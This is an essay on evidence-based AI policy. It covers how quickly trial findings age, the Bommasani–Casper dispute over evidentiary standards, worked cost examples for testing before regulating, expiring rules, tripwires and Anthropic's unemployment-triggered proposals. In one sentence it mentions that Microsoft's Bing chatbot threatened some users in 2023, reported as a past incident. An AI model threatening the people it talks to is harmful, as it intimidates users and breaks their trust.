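Findings about what a model can do go out of date fastest. Hong and colleagues' finding about mid-2025 models is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Their control group's result should stay useful for longer. Experts disagreed before the trial about how well beginners would do without AI, and later studies can compare their own results with the control group's figure of 6.6%.

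Findings about institutions usually change slowly. The Kenyan education ministry paid its contract teachers later than a charity paid its own, and a new AI model would not by itself have fixed the delays. If a trial shows that small firms ignore a reporting rule because the form takes two days to fill in, the finding will probably hold for several generations of models, though it could stop holding if AI becomes able to fill in the form.

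Many questions about AI rules combine both kinds. One example is a rule that a person must check every loan application that an AI system rejects. The number of people it helps depends on how often the system wrongly rejects applicants and how many of these mistakes the checkers catch. Suppose the system wrongly rejects 5% of applicants, and a year-long trial finds that checkers catch 40% of these mistakes. The rule then saves 2 in every 100 applicants from a wrongful rejection. If a new system wrongly rejects only 1%, the regulator can measure the new error rate in a few days, using past applications whose correct outcome it knows, and multiply it by the same 40% instead of running another year-long trial. The rule now helps only 0.4 in every 100 applicants, which may no longer justify its cost.

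The 40% might change too, because checkers who rarely see a mistake may stop looking carefully. The regulator can test for this every few months by slipping applications with known mistakes into the checkers' ordinary work and counting how many they catch.

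## Deciding before results arrive

A regulator can re-measure a loan system's error rate in days because mistakes are common, each one does limited damage, and past applications supply the right answers. None of these conditions holds for some of the most important questions about AI, and governments must often decide them before any trial could produce results.

### What a trial cannot settle in time

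Some disasters are too rare for a trial to measure how often they happen. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986. For nine successes and no failures, the exact version of the rule of three gives an upper limit of 28% on the failure rate. The engineers who warned against the launch had better evidence than the flight record, because they knew that the rocket's rubber seals stiffened in the cold.

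A trial can't serve its purpose if the step it tests is irreversible, even when the harm is common. Sponsors run a trial so that they can act on the result, but a developer that publishes a model's weights to see what people do with them has already made the full release. A step can also become irreversible gradually. In their California report, Bommasani and colleagues describe how the internet's designers built it for a small community of trusted users. In 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, spread to between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. Researchers had pointed out such weaknesses years before, but the original design stayed in place after the worm, and its flaws later affected commercial users.

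Competition between developers leaves researchers without a comparison group. If one country made its companies test every model for six months before release, and they lost customers to foreign rivals, researchers would learn what happens when one country slows down alone, but very little about what would happen if every country did. Nobody can try out a worldwide agreement on half of the world's developers, because the other half would react to it.

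Economy-wide change has the same problem and takes longer. Researchers can compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, but workers who lose their jobs at the adopting firms may compete for jobs at the others and push wages down there too. Economists therefore need models, as they do for a national basic income. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers enter their own predictions about AI and see the economy they imply. This makes the assumptions easy to inspect but doesn't show which ones are correct.

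### How much evidence a rule needs

In September 2024 California's governor was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most capable AI models. A few days before he vetoed it, Bommasani, Arora and 15 other academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), a short statement on how much evidence such laws need. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They feared that a major law aimed at a poorly understood risk could do more harm than good. They also wanted more transparency, reports of harm after release, and a blueprint that matched possible developments to policy responses.

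Casper and colleagues replied that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies know the most about their models and choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published an account of what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also study easily measured harms more than others. A government that waits for strong evidence will therefore systematically neglect some risks.

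Their main argument is that a high standard of evidence delays rules that would produce better evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. When an ingredient's effects are poorly understood, there can be good reason to postpone a ban, but the uncertainty is a reason to require the label. They list 15 process rules for AI, including model registration, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

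Given this distinction, the two sides disagree less than the tone of the debate suggests. Bommasani's group wanted the high standard only for highly committal policy, and few of the 15 rules fit that description. Casper and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the group also called for a registry and incident reporting, but object that the proposal gave regulators no particular role in either. The objection is fair, since a company with something to hide is unlikely to disclose it voluntarily. But they are too quick to assume that process rules impose almost no burden. If a developer must complete an outside assessment before release, and the few qualified assessors are busy for three months, the rule delays the product as a temporary ban would.

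Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen academics had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI firms. The academics should have disclosed these ties in the statement, but the omission does not make their argument about poorly understood laws wrong. Their 2025 follow-up lists such ties.

Since then the two sides have moved closer on process rules. Stanford HAI, the institute where Bommasani works, presents the follow-up as a call for policy that helps produce evidence faster. The California report, of which he was a lead writer, also recommends rules that generate evidence. It argues that the science of testing AI is too young for governments to insist on randomised trials, and it also accepts modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison. It notes that people can predict a nuclear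 weapon would do great damage without seeing one explode.

Later in 2025, Bommasani argued in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that many organisations now produce evidence but none turns it into a scientific consensus. He wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to try, borrowing methods from the UN's climate panel. He cites Casper on the industry's interest in shaping AI policy and thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage the problem. Those rules would have to cover cases like that of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the California report's three leaders, who has since agreed to become Anthropic's chief of global affairs.

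Casper has gone beyond process rules. In April 2025 he published *Smokescreen*, which compares the corporate capture of AI research to the tobacco industry's methods. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, he supported taxes and regulation to restrain the leading AI companies. A Lawfare commentary, however, still warns that policymakers are moving too fast. The remaining dispute is therefore mostly about substantive rules and what counts as evidence for them.

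Historical comparison is the most questionable of the wider kinds of evidence, because writers can choose their cases. The California report treats the internet as a warning about acting too late, while *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) treats it as a success for a government that mostly left a new technology alone. The first may be right about security and the second about commerce. The California report also describes how ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly stressed uncertainty. This is a good example of useful modelling, but it was chosen when the warning was already known to be correct. *Radical Optionality* gives an opposing example, a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers soon made obsolete.

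Simulations have a similar weakness, since their results depend on what the modeller puts in. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) suggests using them mainly to look for unintended consequences, such as firms redesigning a product to escape a legal category. That seems a realistic use for them.

### The cost of waiting

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) advises governments neither to wait for definitive proof nor to impose broad restrictions on speculative grounds. This advice is hard to disagree with, but it does not specify how long governments should wait before acting.

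An example with invented numbers gives some idea. Suppose a rule costs 10 a year and prevents all of a certain harm. The harm is 40 a year with probability 0.3 and otherwise zero, so on average it costs 12 a year. The government plans for five years, and a free test lasting T years would reveal whether the harm is real. It has four options:

- It can keep the rule for all five years, which costs 5 × 10, or 50.
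- It can do nothing, which costs 5 × 12, or 60 on average.
- It can test without the rule, which costs 12T. Afterwards it adopts the rule only if the harm is real, which costs another 0.3 × 10 × (5 − T). The total is 15 + 9T.
- It can test with the rule in force, which costs 10T, and repeal the rule if the harm turns out not to exist. The total is 15 + 7T.

Waiting for results is worthwhile if the test is short. Testing for a year without the rule costs 24, less than half the cost of keeping the rule throughout. Each extra year adds 9, so waiting costs more than keeping the rule throughout once the test's length, T, exceeds 35 ÷ 9, or about 3.9 years. Keeping the rule in force during the test lowers the cost by 2 a year, because the rule costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent.

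Two changes to the assumptions matter a great deal. First, the harm may be irreversible, so that once it starts, it continues for all five years whatever the government does. Second, the government may be unlikely to repeal a rule that proves unnecessary. The table assumes a one-in-five chance of repeal.

| Length of test | No rule during test | Rule during test, certain repeal | Rule during test, repeal unlikely | No rule during test, irreversible harm |
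|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 24 | 22 | 44.4 | 60 |
| 2 years | 33 | 29 | 45.8 | 60 |
| 3 years | 42 | 36 | 47.2 | 60 |
| 4 years | 51 | 43 | 48.6 | 60 |

If the harm is irreversible, testing without the rule costs as much as doing nothing, because the result arrives too late to help. Even a permanent rule, which costs 50, is better than either. But if the chance of irreversible harm were 0.1 instead of 0.3, doing nothing would cost 20, while a permanent rule would still cost 50. A one-year test with the rule in force would cost only 14, provided the government repealed the rule if the test found no harm.

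If repeal is unlikely and the harm can be reversed, the case for waiting is much stronger. With a two-year test, introducing the rule first is better than waiting only if the chance of repealing an unnecessary rule is above about 81%. Winter and Bullock say that regulation tends to be hard to change once it exists, and they oppose strict early rules partly for this reason. For anyone who agrees with them about repeal but worries about irreversible harm, the choice depends on how likely that harm is.

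The example also assumes that the test works while the rule is in force, but researchers can't observe harm if the rule prevents all of it. If the harm would stay with each firm's own customers, the government could exempt a tenth of firms by lottery, which would raise the cost of a two-year test only from 29 to 29.4. An exemption would be reckless for a harm that spreads to everyone, such as an engineered disease, so researchers would have to rely on laboratory tests.

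Nobody knows the true probability of most of the risks in this debate. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who argue that estimating the probability of disaster from very advanced AI is meaningless without past data to check the estimate against. Governments still have to decide, but they don't need an exact probability. In the example, a permanent rule is worth having if the chance of harm is above one in four, so officials need to judge only whether the chance is higher or lower than that.

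### Acting without a permanent commitment

Governments and companies can act early in ways that are less burdensome than a permanent restriction, and reporting duties are the least burdensome. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the scope of this duty is legally uncertain because it depends on one definition. If companies read the definition narrowly, the AI Office will hear of few incidents and may mistake the low number of reports for evidence that the models are safe.

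California and New York require developers to publish their policies for dealing with catastrophic risks. This lets outsiders check the policies, but companies cannot publish their most sensitive information. Winter and Bullock therefore want confidential reports to the federal government as well. They estimate that a proposed rule of this kind would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

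Requiring reports can also change what companies write down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns firms about documents an opposing lawyer could use in court, such as an engineer's email about a possible design fault. A company that follows this advice may have little to show a regulator. A duty to document risks means companies can't choose to leave them unrecorded, although it cannot prevent the first disaster.

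**A rule that expires** deals with the problem of repeal because it ends unless the legislature renews it. Utah's 2024 AI law, which requires some businesses to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, was due to expire in May 2025. Before then, legislators narrowed this requirement and extended the law to July 2027. The deadline made them review the law within about a year, which ordinary laws seldom require.

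An expiry date creates the opposite danger, that a useful rule will lapse. Suppose the rule in the invented example expires after a two-year test, and legislators fail to renew it one time in five when it is needed. The expected cost is 34.4, compared with 45.8 for an ordinary rule that legislators are unlikely to repeal. The expiring rule looks much better here, but a lapse could be disastrous if the harm it is meant to prevent is irreversible. An expiry date also achieves little if legislators always extend the rule without reviewing new evidence, so the law should require an evaluation before each vote.

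**Building safeguards before they are needed** helps when a danger could appear faster than anyone could respond. In February 2025 Anthropic said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger protections, which were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with those protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

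The results of Active Site's laboratory trial of beginners came out nine months after that release and were still inconclusive, so even a company that had waited for them would not have had a clear answer. Early safeguards also have a drawback, since a filter for dangerous biology is likely to block some legitimate research. But the company can loosen a filter within days, while building a good one takes months.

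### Policies tied to a signal

A government can also decide in advance what it will do if a measurement passes a set threshold. In 2024, Transformer described such "tripwires" for AI models. If a model could give dangerous advice, for example, its developer would have to show that even a determined user could not get that advice from it. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear can still agree on such a rule, because it takes effect only if the danger appears.

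In June 2026 Anthropic applied a similar idea to unemployment. Anthropic (2026) grouped its proposals for the United States into three tiers:

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for every American, wage insurance, training grants |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, payments for basic needs, rules to manage the pace of job losses |
| Unprecedented | New taxes, possibly a basic income or public shares in AI companies |

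According to Fortune (2026), the latest unemployment rate at the time was 4.3%. The company chose unemployment as the main trigger because it is regularly measured and widely understood. It also wants governments to watch wages, underemployment, labour force participation and workers' share of national income.

The unemployment rate counts people without jobs only if they are looking for work. Suppose a town has 95 people in work and 5 looking for it, an unemployment rate of 5%. If five more lose their jobs and keep looking, the rate rises to 10%. If three of those five stop looking, it rises only to 7.2%, even though the same number of people lost their jobs.

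The rate also doesn't show why people are out of work. The cause hardly matters for unemployment insurance, which should help someone who loses a job in a banking crisis as much as someone replaced by AI. But rules that slow down AI would do little good in a banking crisis, so a trigger for them needs a second measurement, such as job losses concentrated in the occupations that use AI most.

The United States already has a trigger of this kind. Since 1970, its Extended Benefits programme has lengthened unemployment insurance in states with high unemployment. Anthropic notes that the programme's triggers can activate late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions as well. Anthropic proposes an automatic extension that would be the same in every state.

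Some policies have to start before there is any signal. Anthropic wants the investment accounts to begin before any disruption is visible, because money invested early has more time to grow. A trigger works only if officials have already built the response, because administrative systems take time to set up. During the pandemic, many states needed months to deliver emergency benefits through outdated computer systems.

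Anthropic has an interest in these proposals. It sells the technology that may replace workers, and Fortune reports that it was preparing to offer shares to the public. *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks the government to let the investment accounts hold stakes in AI companies, which would create new buyers for shares like Anthropic's. The company's framework also delays rules on the pace of job losses until unemployment is near 10%, when, by its own description, disruption has reached tens of millions of families. Anthropic reasonably argues that such rules must apply to every firm, since one that slows down alone "simply cedes the market", but this argument also suits the company.

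On the other hand, the company calls for compulsory reporting by AI developers, including itself, and says it is willing to help pay for the responses. It also publishes evidence that does not support its warnings. In July 2026, according to Fortune, its economist Peter McCrory reported that AI had had no significant effect on the American labour market so far. A month earlier, its chief executive had suggested that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology. Both statements could be true, since the chief executive was describing a possible future. A trigger is useful here because people can agree to it without accepting that forecast.

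### Trials for an economy that does not exist yet

Anthropic also committed $200 million to research on which of these policies would work. *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) says the fund will mainly support projects costing $5 million to $30 million, including large randomised trials. It calls for researchers to publish findings at key milestones, because early signs can be more useful than a firm answer that comes late. Possible projects include automatic triggers for unemployment insurance and long basic income pilots that pay enough to live on.

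Such pilots are expensive. A $30 million grant would pay 250 people $2,000 a month for five years, with nothing left for the research. With another 250 people in a control group, the formula used for Stockton gives a minimum detectable effect of about 0.25 standard deviations, or 12 percentage points of employment if a third of participants have jobs. Larger trials have found changes of 4 or 5 points, and the fund would need to pay more to detect effects that small. It says it can do so for exceptional projects.

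In *There is no randomising a technological revolution*, Oliver Hanney raises a more basic objection that a bigger sample would not answer. He expects development economists to run many good trials of AI tools that will be out of date by the time the results appear, while governments get little independent advice on questions that matter more to them, such as which industries will still provide jobs. He wants economists to do more scenario planning and modelling of whole economies, and to share their views publicly when they are 70% or 80% confident instead of waiting for 95%.

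The objection is strong for basic income. A pilot in 2027 would pay people who could look for work themselves and whose neighbours have jobs. Anthropic's third tier describes an economy in which many people cannot find work. That difference might heavily affect whether recipients would be content or keep studying, and no lottery can create such an economy in advance. The research agenda partly concedes this when it says that randomised trials alone may add only incremental evidence on some questions.

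But a trial can still test how well agencies would carry out a response. The fund's most promising idea is a "fire drill", in which a state would rapidly expand selected training or job placement programmes. This would show how fast an agency can hire staff and whether the quality of its help falls during rapid growth, as it did in Kenya's contract teacher programme. Researchers could run the drill in randomly chosen counties while unemployment is low, and most of the administrative faults they found would probably matter in a crisis too.

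Many countries have few benefit systems to test. Anthropic cites an estimate that only 52% of the world's population has any social protection. Hanney worries most about countries such as Pakistan and the Philippines, where call centres and online freelancers sell the kind of routine services that AI may replace first. A government without unemployment insurance has no benefits for a trigger to extend, so it would first have to build a register of workers and a way to pay them.
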